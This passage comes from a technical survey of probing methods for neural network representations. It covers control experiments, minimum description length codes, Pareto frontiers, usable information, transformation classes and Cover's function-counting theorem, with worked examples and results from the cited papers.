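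Researchers trained a 350-million-parameter transformer on 500,000 short programs that steer a robot around an 8-by-8 grid. Each program has six to ten instructions and follows five pairs of grids, which show the world before and after the program runs. The training text never shows the grid partway through a run. Given new pairs of grids, the trained model wrote a correct program 92.4% of the time.

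For each instruction the model wrote, a probe then predicted where the robot would end up relative to the start, which direction it would face, and whether an obstacle would block its way. The probe's only input was the model's activations at that step, averaged over the layers. Jin and Rinard combine the three accuracies into one score by taking their geometric mean.

A good score is consistent with two explanations. The model may keep track of the robot as it writes the program. Or its activations may contain only the starting grids and the instructions so far, in which case the probe has learned to run the program. Jin and Rinard call the second explanation the *syntactic record* hypothesis. To test it, they reassigned the instructions in two ways:

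| Instruction | Original meaning | Under "flip" | Under "adversarial" |
|---|---|---|---|
| move | go forward one square | unchanged | turn left |
| turnLeft | turn left | turn right | turn right |
| turnRight | turn right | turn left | go forward one square |
| putMarker | put down a marker | unchanged | turn left |
| pickMarker | pick up a marker | unchanged | turn right |

Suppose the robot faces north with nothing in its way, and the program is "turnRight, move". Under the original meanings, it ends one square to the east, facing east. Under "flip", it ends one square to the west, facing west. Under "adversarial", it takes one step north and then turns to face west.

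Jin and Rinard ran the model's programs again under the new meanings and trained new probes to predict the new states from the *original* activations. If the activations were only a list of grids and instructions, a probe should learn the new meanings as easily as the old ones. The scores, in percent, were lower for both sets of new meanings:

| Probe | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
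| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| MLP, two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

They reject the syntactic record hypothesis, partly because the "flip" gap tends to grow as the model gets better at writing programs. For the linear probe, the model's accuracy accounts for 87% of the variation in the gap over the second half of training ($R^2 = 0.869$). The control also corrects a misleading result. At one point early in training, the model wrote nine pickMarker instructions whatever the grids showed, so the robot's state was trivial to predict and the original probes scored highly. The "flip" probes scored just as highly, so the original probes' scores were not evidence against the hypothesis.

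The size of the gap is harder to interpret. "Flip" lowers the most flexible probe's score by only 1.7 points. This could mean that the probe itself computes most of the robot's state, but the gap would also be small if the model represented that state perfectly, because the new path is usually a mirror image of the old one and a flexible probe can learn to reflect it.

The "adversarial" meanings give a larger gap, but they are harder to compute. Under the original meanings, pickMarker and putMarker affect neither the robot's position nor its direction, so a probe needs only the other three instructions. Under the adversarial meanings, every instruction turns or moves the robot. A probe that ran the program from a list of its instructions would have more to compute and might score lower for that reason alone. "Flip" avoids this problem because it only exchanges left and right.

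Both comparisons have another weakness. The model's prompt contains the final grids, which show where the robot ends up under the original meanings. If the activations retain some of this information, they will help a probe predict the original states more directly than the altered ones, even if the model never computes the steps in between. Reassigning the instructions does not change these grids, so the design cannot rule out this explanation.

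The statistical evidence is also weaker for the more flexible probes. For the two-layer MLP, the adversarial gap for the current state does not grow significantly with the model's accuracy ($p = 0.169$), and all the tests use a small number of checkpoints from a single training run. This probe scored 85.4 under the original meanings and 83.1 under the adversarial ones for the robot's state two instructions earlier, but 77.3 and 65.6 for the state two instructions ahead. One plausible explanation is that the activations contain a usable list of past instructions, from which the two-layer probe can compute almost any meaning, but less information about instructions the model has yet to write.

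The experiment, especially the linear probe's result under "flip", is therefore reasonable evidence that the activations contain more than a list of instructions. It does not measure how much of the 82.3 is due to the model, and it cannot show whether the model uses the robot's state to choose its next instruction.

### Sentences made of nonsense words

Probes for grammar can also succeed by using what the words mean. In "the dog chased the ball", anyone who knows what dogs and balls are can guess which did the chasing with little help from the grammar. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested this with "Jabberwocky" sentences, named after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. They took sentences from an English corpus with hand-checked syntax trees and replaced the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with invented words of the same grammatical type and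 with ordinary English endings. They left the trees and small words such as "the" and "of" unchanged.

They trained two kinds of probe on normal sentences and tested them on both versions. The structural probe predicts how many steps apart two words are in the tree, while the perceptron probe learns distances that make the whole predicted tree match the correct one. The probes read activations from the large BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa models.

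Every network's score fell. With the perceptron probe, the share of tree edges identified correctly fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points, but all three networks still beat the baselines. BERT scored 20.4 points above word vectors that carry no information about the rest of the sentence. The structural probe is scored by the rank correlation between predicted and correct distances. On this measure, BERT's lead over a baseline that always guesses the most typical tree for a sentence's length shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's shrank from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2's score fell to 0.580, just below the 0.584 obtained by linking each word to the next.

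Replacing the words with nonsense words removes most of the meaning but leaves the syntax tree intact, so a fall in accuracy suggests that the probe was relying on meaning. A random-label control would not separate grammar from meaning, because a probe can use the words' meanings to predict the tree without memorising anything.

Unlike Jin and Rinard, who retrain the probe on fixed activations, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell keep the probe fixed and change the activations. The fall could therefore come from the networks processing unfamiliar words less well, whatever the probe relies on. The probes were not trained on these words, and presumably neither were the networks. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell draw no conclusion about how much syntax the networks encode. They say that a fair test would also train the probes on nonsense sentences, but they did not have enough invented words to do so.

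They also doubt that a near-perfect score would show a deep understanding of syntax. Both probes predict trees without directions or labels, and a five-word sentence has only 125 such trees, some of them much more common than others. If the probe also had to predict which word in each link depends on the other and what the grammatical relation is, there would be just over a billion possible trees.

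## Measuring the description length of the labels

A probe's accuracy doesn't measure how much the probe had to learn to reach it. Hewitt and Liang's MLPs were almost as accurate on random tags as on real ones, though the random tags presumably required far more memorising. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaces accuracy with a number of bits that takes this learning into account.

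### Sending labels to someone who has the representations

Suppose Alice has representations $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and their labels $y_1,\dots,y_n$, such as word vectors and parts of speech. Bob has only the representations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If there are $K$ possible labels and she makes no use of the representations, she can use the *uniform code*, which spends the same number of bits on every label:

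$$L^{\text{unif}} = n\log_2 K.$$

If Alice and Bob both have a trained probe $p$, she can spend fewer bits on the labels that the probe predicts well:

$$L_p = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i).$$

A label takes 0.15 bits to encode if the probe gives it a probability of 0.9, and 6.6 bits if the probe gives it a probability of 0.01. The sum of these code lengths over all the labels is the probe's cross-entropy loss, so training a probe shortens the code.

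But Bob does not have the trained probe. If the bits needed to give it to him were not counted, Alice could use a probe that had memorised every label and send even random labels in close to zero bits. The *description length* therefore also includes the bits needed to get the probe to Bob. It is short only if some probe is accurate and takes few bits to send or learn.

Pimentel and colleagues advise using the best-performing probe, however complex, which amounts to counting the bits needed to encode the labels and ignoring the bits needed to describe the probe. Their approach is connected to description length because the mutual information between representations and labels limits how many bits any code can save on average. A short code therefore requires the representations to contain information about the labels, but the code may be long even when they do.

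### Two ways to pay for the probe

It would be very wasteful for Alice to send every weight of the probe. The default probe in Voita and Titov's tagging experiments has about 2 million weights, which would take about 66 million bits at 32 bits each. The uniform code needs only about 5 million bits for all 950,028 training labels.

The *variational code* saves bits by sending each weight only as precisely as it needs to be. Alice and Bob agree in advance on a prior $\alpha$, a probability distribution over the weights $\theta$. Alice then fits a second distribution $\beta$, which is narrow for weights that must be exact and wide for weights that hardly matter. The code length is

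$$L^{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\big[L_{p_\theta}\big].$$

The first term is the description length of the probe, measured by how far $\beta$ has moved from the prior. A weight whose distribution stays at the prior adds nothing to it. The second term is the description length of the labels, $L_p$ from above, averaged over probes $p_\theta$ whose weights are drawn from $\beta$. Training minimises the sum. The prior favours switching off whole units, so training also shows how large a probe the task needs.

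With the *online code*, Alice never sends the probe at all. She and Bob agree on its architecture, its random starting weights and its training procedure, and divide the labels into blocks that end at positions $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$. Alice sends the first block with the uniform code. Both of them then train the same probe on that block, and she uses it to encode the second block. They retrain on everything sent so far before each further block. The total is

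$$L^{\text{online}} = t_1\log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big),$$

where $\theta_i$ are the weights after training on the first $t_i$ labels. The first term pays for the labels that Alice sends before there is a trained probe. Each term in the sum is the cost of a new block under a probe that has not seen it. Voita and Titov start with 0.1% of the data and roughly double the amount at each step.

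The variational and online codes formalise two earlier methods. Hewitt and Liang separated real from random tags by shrinking the probe, and the variational code counts the size of the probe as part of the description length. Zhang and Bowman separated trained from untrained networks by giving the probe fewer labels, and the online code gets longer when the probe needs more labels.

### A worked example

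Suppose Alice has 1,000 yes-or-no labels, so the uniform code takes 1,000 bits. The table compares a regular task, where the labels follow a simple pattern in the representations, with a memorised one, where each word has an arbitrary label. All the figures are invented.

| Block | Labels | Regular, bits per label | Regular, total | Memorised, bits per label | Memorised, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
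| 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.95 | 95 |
| 3 | 200 | 0.2 | 40 | 0.85 | 170 |
| 4 | 600 | 0.1 | 60 | 0.6 | 360 |
| All | 1,000 | | **250** | | **725** |

The memorised task also comes to take fewer bits per label, because words recur and the probe has already learned some of their labels, but the label of each new word still takes a full bit.

Voita and Titov estimate how much of the total is effort by subtracting the number of bits needed to encode the labels using a probe trained on all the data. Suppose (again with invented figures) that this final probe needs 80 bits for the regular labels and only 20 for the memorised ones, because it has stored them all. The effort is then 170 bits for the regular task and 705 for the memorised one. The memorised task would have looked easier if judged only by the probe's final fit to the training data.

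The online code also distinguishes random vectors for the 16 truth functions from vectors that contain the truth tables, although a linear decoder can score 100% on both. The uniform code takes 64 bits to send the tables. With random vectors, the online code also takes about 64 bits, because the tables already sent don't help to predict the next one. With vectors that contain the tables, it takes about 32 bits, because the last eight tables add almost no bits once the probe has learned from the first eight.

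### Real and random tags

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's tagging experiment on ELMo, including the control task that gives each word a random tag. They used an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The table gives accuracy in percent and code lengths in kilobits. Layer 0 contains ELMo's word vectors before any context is added.

| Layer | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, control | Variational, real | Variational, control | Online, real | Online, control |
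|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 | 267 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 | 115 | 717 |

On layer 1, accuracy differs by less than six points between the real and random tags, but the code for the random tags is more than five times as long. The variational code also requires a much larger probe for the random tags. After training pruned the unneeded units, the probe's two hidden layers had 55 and 35 units for the real tags, compared with 272 and 260 for the random ones.

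On layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, yet the code for the real tags is shorter. Voita and Titov conclude that description length is correct here and accuracy is not. But the accuracy is not a mistake. A word's random tag never depends on context, while its real tag sometimes does, so vectors without context really do allow better predictions of the random tags. Description length gives a different result because it also counts the cost of learning them. (The paper describes the control codes as at least twice as long in general, but on layer 0 they are only 1.6 to 1.75 times as long.)

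The control task's code has a minimum length that does not depend on the network. Each distinct word gets an independently drawn tag, so if there are $V$ distinct words and a draw has an entropy of $H$ bits, no code can use fewer than $VH$ bits on average. The real tags have no such minimum, because words with the same part of speech may have similar vectors, which lets the probe predict the tags of words it has not yet seen. The gap between the code lengths is therefore evidence of this similarity, which accuracy on words the probe has already memorised would not reveal.

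Description length does not settle which ELMo layer represents parts of speech better. Layer 1 has the shorter code for the real tags, but Hewitt and Liang argued that this layer might have an unfair advantage because its vectors make words easier to identify. The control code is also shorter on layer 1, which is consistent with words being easier to identify there. Under the variational code, the control code is 5.5 times as long as the real code on layer 1 and 5.9 times as long on layer 2, so a researcher who uses this ratio to correct for word identity would put layer 2 slightly ahead.

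### Probe sizes and random seeds

Voita and Titov repeated the tagging experiment with ten probes, which had one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. On layer 0, eight of the probes were more accurate on the random tags, and the other two were more accurate on the real tags. All ten gave a shorter code for the real tags.

The code lengths for the real tags hardly changed across the probes. On layer 1, they ranged from 82 to 85 kilobits for the variational code and from 87 to 96 for the online code. The online codes for the control task varied more, from 477 to 790 kilobits. The smallest probes had the longest codes, presumably because they could not store all the random tags. The real tags therefore had shorter codes with all of these probes, but the size of the difference depended on the probe.

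Accuracy on the real tags was also fairly stable across the ten probes, and it was always higher for layer 1 than for layer 2. But when Voita and Titov changed the random seed, the order could reverse. With one seed, accuracy was 97.48% on layer 1 and 97.31% on layer 2, and with another it was 97.38% and 97.48%. The code lengths of the layers remained clearly different for all five seeds.

### Trained and untrained encoders

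To compare ELMo with untrained networks, Voita and Titov kept its trained word vectors and replaced all the weights above them with random matrices. They used seven tasks, including labelling phrases, naming a phrase's role in an event, and deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing (coreference). The table gives accuracy in percent and code lengths in kilobits for layer 1.

| Task | Accuracy, trained | Accuracy, untrained | Variational, trained | Variational, untrained | Online, trained | Online, untrained |
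|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 97.8 | 95.7 | 209 | 273 | 192 | 294 |
| Phrase types | 86.4 | 77.6 | 603 | 877 | 570 | 1,081 |
| Dependency labels | 94.0 | 90.3 | 80 | 103 | 74 | 106 |
| Named entities | 95.0 | 93.5 | 27 | 34 | 27 | 35 |
| Semantic roles | 91.9 | 84.4 | 228 | 306 | 212 | 365 |
| Coreference | 92.9 | 90.7 | 50.3 | 54.5 | 51 | 65 |
| Relations between nouns | 75.2 | 69.1 | 8.0 | 9.7 | 8.8 | 11.8 |

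The trained encoder has the shorter code on every task, so training made all these labels easier to learn. The one exception on layer 2 is coreference, where the variational code is shorter for the untrained encoder (54.3 against 56.8 kilobits), although the online code is still shorter for the trained one (55 against 65). The two codes usually agree, but they can rank a pair of representations differently when the difference is small.

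These results are weaker evidence that accuracy hides the effect of training, since accuracy was also higher for the trained encoder on every task. For parts of speech, accuracy was 97.8% with the trained encoder and 95.7% with the untrained one, so the untrained encoder led to almost twice as many errors, while its online code was only about one and a half times as long. Some of the apparent advantage of description length comes from comparing a ratio of bits with a difference in percentage points.

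### Accuracy plotted against complexity

Description length adds a measure of the probe's complexity to a measure of its errors. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) treat the two separately in *Pareto Probing*. They argue that choosing probes for accuracy alone measures only what the sentence contains, while choosing them for simplicity alone favours representations that encode only the word's identity.

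Their method trains many probes on the same representation and plots accuracy against complexity. A probe is *Pareto optimal* if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate, and the Pareto-optimal probes form a curve called the frontier. One representation is clearly better than another if its frontier is higher at every level of complexity. The area under the curve, the *Pareto hypervolume*, summarises the frontier in one number, but they recommend always showing the curve too.

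They measure a linear probe's complexity by the rank of its weight matrix or by the matrix's nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values and roughly measures its size. For MLPs, they shuffle the labels among individual words and record how accurately the probe fits the shuffled training data. Hewitt and Liang instead measure control accuracy on held-out text, where memorising helps because a word keeps its random tag.

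On part-of-speech tagging in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, a linear probe did better at every nuclear norm with fastText vectors or with vectors that only identify the word than with BERT. A lookup table of each word's most common tag scored 86% in English, so the task leaves little room for context to help. On the harder task of predicting a sentence's whole dependency tree, BERT's hypervolume in English was 0.57, compared with 0.40 for fastText. BERT also led in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but in Marathi it scored 0.25 and fastText 0.27.

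*Pareto Probing* uses these results to argue for harder tasks. They also show that the ranking of representations can depend on how complexity is measured. In Basque, BERT's hypervolume for tagging was slightly below fastText's under the nuclear norm (0.85 against 0.86) but slightly above it under rank (0.78 against 0.76). Using a frontier avoids having to decide how many extra errors to accept for a simpler probe, but researchers still have to choose a measure of simplicity.

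### Information that a limited observer can use

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) redefines information. Its example is an encrypted message, which has high mutual information with the sender's plans because unlimited computation could decrypt it, but is useless to someone who cannot break the code.

They fix a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that the observer may use. Each predictor $f$ takes $X$, or no input at all (written $\varnothing$), and returns a probability distribution over $Y$. The remaining uncertainty is the loss of the best predictor in the family:

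$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[X](Y)\big].$$

*Usable information*, or $\mathcal{V}$-information, is the amount by which seeing $X$ reduces that uncertainty:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

The family must also allow the observer to ignore $X$, which ensures that usable information is never negative. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every function, the definition gives ordinary mutual information.

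Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through computation. Decrypting a message makes it more useful to an observer who can read but cannot decrypt. Similarly, a network's later layers can contain more usable information about grammar than the sentence does, even though they cannot contain more mutual information. Measuring usable information therefore avoids Pimentel and colleagues' conclusion that BERT's vectors are no more informative than the original text.

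Usable information is also easier to estimate. Suppose the predictors' log-probabilities lie between $-B$ and $B$. For $N$ examples, Xu and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-2\delta$, the estimate $\hat I_{\mathcal{V}}$ satisfies

$$\big|I_{\mathcal{V}} - \hat I_{\mathcal{V}}\big| \;\le\; 4\,\mathfrak{R}_N + 2B\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{N}}.$$

Here $\mathfrak{R}_N$ is the Rademacher complexity of the family's log-probabilities, which measures how well they can fit random noise on $N$ examples. The bound is therefore loose for families that memorise easily. Both terms typically shrink as $1/\sqrt{N}$, so four times as much data halves the bound.

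But this definition doesn't count the effort of finding the best predictor within the family. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains all linear decoders, the 16 random vectors have the full 4 bits of usable information, because some linear decoder reproduces all 16 truth tables. Vectors with the tables written into them would have the same 4 bits. The online code differs between the two cases, at about 64 bits for the random vectors and about 32 bits for the vectors that contain the tables.

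*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) builds on usable information and describes a version of it for single examples, which is negative when the model would predict better by ignoring the input. The paper notes that averaging these values over a subgroup does not strictly give the subgroup's usable information, because the model was trained on a different distribution. For instance, the average over a test set's negated sentences would depend on how the probe had learned to treat the other sentences.

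### Surplus description length

The length of a code also depends on how many labels there are, and this can change which representation looks best. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) explains this with a curve that plots a probe's loss on new data against the number of labels used to train it. The usual held-out score corresponds to the height of this curve at one point, and the online description length is the area under it up to $n$ labels. If the curves of two representations cross, which one has the shorter description length can depend on $n$.

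For example, suppose each input is a string of $d$ bits, labeled by whether a fixed selection of those bits contains an odd number of ones. One representation is a single bit that matches the label 90% of the time, and the other is the raw string. With few labels, the single bit gives the shorter code. But a learner can solve for the selection exactly from $d$ linearly independent strings and their labels, and then predict every further label, so the raw string eventually gives the shorter code.

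Whitney and colleagues found a similar reversal in part-of-speech tagging with ELMo. The code for layer 0 was 12% shorter than the code for layer 1 with 461 labels, but 76% longer with 474,838. For many languages and properties, researchers may have only a few hundred labels with which to compare layers.

The proposed solution is to fix the loss that counts as success. Let $L(i)$ be the expected loss on new data after training on $i$ labels, and let $\varepsilon$ be the highest acceptable loss. The *surplus description length* is

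$$L^{\text{surplus}} = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\max\{0,\, L(i)-\varepsilon\}.$$

The surplus counts only the bits above $\varepsilon$, so it stops growing once the probe's loss falls to $\varepsilon$. In the invented example, let $\varepsilon$ be 0.2 bits per label. The regular task has a surplus of $80 + 30 = 110$ bits from its first two blocks and nothing after that. Another 10,000 labels at 0.1 bits each would raise its description length from 250 to 1,250 bits, but the surplus would still be 110. For the memorised task, we know only that the surplus is at least 525 bits, because the probe never reaches $\varepsilon$.

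A simpler alternative, *$\varepsilon$ sample complexity*, is the number of labels needed to reach $\varepsilon$. For an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 on the ELMo task, Whitney and colleagues report about 238,000 labels for layer 1 and 475,000 for layer 2. Layer 0 did not reach $\varepsilon$. With 461 labels, none of the layers did, so the method gave lower bounds and did not identify a best layer.

This replaces the choice of $n$ with a choice of $\varepsilon$, which can also change the ranking. In the example with strings of bits, a tolerance of 0.5 bits favours the noisy single bit, while a tolerance of 0.1 bits rules it out. Still, the choice of $\varepsilon$ is easier to defend, because a researcher can say in advance how much error would count as success.

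### The decoder, the prior and the order of the data

In all these measures, the researcher chooses the decoder or its family, so a short code may reflect that choice more than the representations. *Pareto Probing* raises this objection to the variational code, because a researcher can always pick a prior that gives a favoured probe a short code. The online code has no explicit prior, but its length depends in a similar way on the agreed architecture, starting weights and training procedure.

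In an extreme case, Alice and Bob agree in advance on the decoder that recovers the input text and computes truth tables from it. Sending the correct truth tables then takes no bits for any network whose inputs the decoder can recover. As with selectivity, comparing the network with an untrained one would reveal the problem, but a control task would not.

This case is very different from the probes that Voita and Titov used, which start with no knowledge of grammar. Their results with ten probes and two codes are reasonable evidence that the effect didn't come from one convenient setting. But all ten probes are MLPs, so the results don't show how the comparison would turn out with a very different decoder.

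The length of the online code also depends on the order of the labels. An unrepresentative first block can leave the early probes poorly trained and increase the number of bits needed to encode every later block. Whitney and colleagues note that this causes large random variation on small datasets, and they reduce it by averaging over resampled datasets.

### Removing test items that a probe can memorise

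In *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) question whether such codes are needed. They examined 17 datasets and found that many test items also occur in the training data, always with the same label. They report that memorizing these labels is enough to classify 97.1% of the test words in the Penn Treebank tagging task.

They removed the items that a probe could have memorised in this way and compared BERT with a randomly initialised copy. On the remaining Penn Treebank words, a linear probe scored 83.3% with the trained network and 24.8% with the random one, while an MLP scored 84.3% and 48.8%. Ordinary accuracy also clearly separated the two networks on most of the other tasks. Exceptions included deciding whether two words are linked in the Penn Treebank's dependency trees, where the linear probe scored 64.5% with the trained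 network and 63.1% with the random one.

Removing these items is simpler than computing a code, and the results suggest that much of the earlier similarity between trained and untrained networks came from repeated test items. But removing them addresses only one kind of memorising. It would not reveal whether the decoder works out the answer itself, and it does not measure how many labels the probe needed.

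Ray Choudhury and Kalra also give a theoretical argument. For a simple family of models with $p$ parameters, the description length of the model is approximately $\frac{p}{2}\log n$ when $n$ is large. This is the same for any two networks, so the description length of the probe should not help to distinguish them. However, the formula describes the limit of large $n$, while the length of the online code also depends on the errors that a probe makes when it has seen few labels. Voita and Titov's probes were also not simple linear models, and the measured description length of the probe differed between tasks. Ray Choudhury and Kalra say that their paper is not a general criticism of description-length probing.

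### Short codes and unused information

These formulas depend on the representations, the labels and the decoder, but not on the network's output, so they cannot show whether the network uses the information that the decoder finds.

Suppose someone adds four entries to each of a network's vectors, containing the correct truth table, and sets all the weights from these entries to the next layer to zero. The description length of the truth tables falls sharply, but the network's output stays the same. Conversely, a network might store a property in a form that an MLP needs many examples to learn, while the network's next layer already has the weights to read it. The description length would then be large even though the network relies on the property for every answer.

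## Restricting the decoder to a class of transformations

Description length accounts for a decoder's complexity, but the researcher still chooses the decoder's family. Some tests make this choice part of the hypothesis. The researcher states in advance which maps may link the representations to the target structure, such as rotations or linear maps, and the network fails the test if no map in that *transformation class* fits. A pass supports the corresponding claim, for instance that distances between vectors match distances in a syntax tree. This support is weaker the more other structures the same class could have fitted to the same vectors.

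### From permutations to arbitrary functions

The table lists five classes from narrowest to widest. Each class contains the ones above it, so a test gets easier to pass further down the table.

| Class | What it preserves | Assumption about the encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Permutations of the entries | The values of individual neurons, in a different order | Each neuron has its own meaning |
| Rotations and reflections | Lengths, angles and distances | Distances and angles carry the meaning, and no neuron is special |
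| Invertible linear maps | Straight lines, and which labels a flat boundary can separate | Directions carry the meaning, and their scale is irrelevant |
| Smooth invertible maps | Dimension, connected pieces and loops | The vectors form a shape that may bend but not tear |
| Arbitrary functions | Only that equal vectors get equal answers | Inputs with different labels get different vectors |

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of methods for comparing networks, illustrates some of these classes with points in a plane. Its example of a permutation swaps the two axes, and its example of the second class turns the plane by 120 degrees and reflects it. Below, "rotation" includes reflections.

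Allowing only permutations is too strict for a purely linear network. One can rotate the vectors in one layer and undo the rotation in the next layer's weights without changing any output, so a single neuron could represent any direction in the layer's space. Most networks also apply a nonlinear function to each entry of the vector separately, which makes individual neurons matter more. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) concludes that the choice of axes matters in trained networks, but that a network can reach the same accuracy with more than one choice.

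Limiting a decoder to smooth invertible maps hardly restricts what it can fit on a finite test. Given two equally long lists of distinct points in a space of two or more dimensions, some smooth invertible map sends each point in the first list to the corresponding point in the second. Some intervention experiments use alignment maps from this class. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, warn that looser limits on the allowed maps may permit too many claims about what a system represents.

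Whether a test can distinguish logical structure from random vectors can depend on the class of maps it allows. Consider a test that assigns a vector to each of the 16 truth functions of p and q, then looks for a single map that turns each function's vector into the vector of its negation. If the vectors are random and have 64 dimensions, some linear map will do this, because the 16 vectors are linearly independent and a linear map can send them anywhere. No rotation will, because rotations preserve length and the random vectors for p and "not p" almost surely have different lengths. If each vector is instead the function's truth table, written as four entries of +1 or −1, then reversing every sign is a rotation that negates every function. A test that allows only rotations therefore distinguishes the truth-table vectors from the random ones, while a test that allows all linear maps does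 not.

But rotations can also be too narrow a class. In the truth-table vectors, both p and q are 2 units from "p and q". If we double the entry for "p true, q false" in every vector, the truth tables are just as easy to read, but p is 4 units from "p and q" while q is still 2 units away. No rotation can then exchange p and q while leaving "p and q" in place.

### Counting the labels that a linear decoder can fit

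Linear decoders have a reputation for being safe, and in Hewitt and Liang's tagging experiment the linear probe memorised fewer random tags than the MLPs did. However, how much a linear decoder can memorise depends on the number of examples relative to the number of dimensions.

Take $N$ vectors with $d$ entries each, and suppose that any $d$ of them are linearly independent. There are $2^N$ ways to label the vectors "yes" or "no". A flat boundary through the origin can produce exactly

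$$C(N,d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

of these labellings. The formula is usually named after Thomas Cover, but Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, credits several earlier proofs and traces their method to the mathematician Schläfli.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that adds the vectors one at a time. Suppose a boundary fits the labels so far and passes through the new vector. Tilting it slightly puts the new vector on either side, so both labels are possible. If no fitting boundary passes through the new vector, only one label is possible. Forcing the boundary through a given point removes one dimension, so the first situation arises for $C(N,d-1)$ labellings. Therefore

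$$C(N+1,d) = C(N,d) + C(N,d-1),$$

and repeating this step gives the formula.

The four corners of a square can be used to check the formula. A boundary in the plane that need not pass through the origin has three adjustable numbers instead of two, so the count is $C(4,3) = 2(1+3+3) = 14$ of the 16 possible labellings. The other two are the labelling from the start, which separates corners with equal digits from corners with unequal digits, and its reverse.

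If there are at most as many vectors as dimensions, the formula gives $2^N$, so a linear decoder can fit every labelling. At $N = 2d$ it can fit exactly half of them, because the sum then covers half of a symmetric row of binomial coefficients. In high dimensions, the fraction it can fit falls abruptly around this point. With 4,096 dimensions, a linear decoder fails on about one in 200,000 labellings of 7,800 vectors, but can fit only about one in 200,000 labellings of 8,600.

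### An exact fit that fails on new vectors

We can write down the linear decoder for the 16 random vectors explicitly. Let $H$ be the 16-by-64 matrix with one vector in each row, and let $T$ be the 16-by-4 matrix of truth tables, again with +1 and −1. The decoder

$$W = T^{\top}(HH^{\top})^{-1}H$$

returns the correct table for every vector, because $WH^{\top} = T^{\top}(HH^{\top})^{-1}HH^{\top} = T^{\top}$. The inverse exists because the rows of $H$ are linearly independent.

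Suppose we fit $W$ to only 12 of the functions and test it on the other four. The decoder still gets all 12 fitted functions right. For a withheld vector $h$, we take the sign of each entry of $Wh$ as the decoded bit. Because the vectors are random, $h$ is as likely as $-h$, and swapping them flips all four decoded bits. Each bit is therefore right with probability one half, so the decoder gets on average eight of the 16 withheld bits right.

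Reducing the number of dimensions also limits the fit. If we toss a coin for each of the 64 bits, a linear decoder can reproduce all of them from 16 random vectors in 64 or 16 dimensions. The probability of this falls to one in 16 in eight dimensions and about one in ten million in four.

Cover also asks when the training labels determine the label of a new vector. A new vector is *ambiguous* if some boundaries that fit all the training labels put it on the "yes" side and others put it on the "no" side. If the labelling is chosen at random from those that a boundary through the origin can fit, the probability that a new vector is ambiguous is $C(N,d-1)/C(N,d)$. This probability equals one whenever there are fewer training vectors than dimensions. In high dimensions it stays close to one up to $2d$ training vectors, and for $N = \beta d$ with $\beta > 2$ it approaches $1/(\beta - 1)$. For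 a layer with 4,096 entries, reducing it to 10% would take about 45,000 labels.

Real probes often generalise from far fewer labels than this. Cover's analysis deliberately leaves out two things that can help: vectors of the same category may cluster together, and training tends to place the boundary midway between categories. Success on new examples, unlike success on the training examples, is therefore evidence that the vectors are arranged in a way that suits the labels. But the arrangement may follow some other feature that correlates with the labels, as the planted "Banana" showed.

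### Measures that ignore linear maps

The same problem affects measures that compare two sets of representations without training a decoder. These measures take two matrices of activations, with one row per example and one column per neuron. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) show in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that a measure that is unchanged by invertible linear maps cannot distinguish any two representations when there are at least as many neurons as examples.

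Suppose $X$ and $Y$ both have $n$ linearly independent rows, one for each example. Some invertible matrix $A$ then satisfies $XA = Y$, because an invertible linear map can send any set of independent vectors to any other set of the same size. The measure ignores such maps, so

$$s(X,Z) = s(XA,Z) = s(Y,Z)$$

for every $Z$. For example, let $X$ contain the 16 random vectors, and let $Y$ contain vectors with the truth tables in four entries and random numbers in the other 60. Every measure of this kind gives $X$ and $Y$ the same similarity to anything else.

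Linear probes have a related limitation. *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks* (2023) points out that if an invertible linear map connects two networks' representations, the best linear probe has exactly the same loss on both for any labels. (The probe that training finds may still differ, because early stopping and penalties on large weights depend on the scale of the vectors.)

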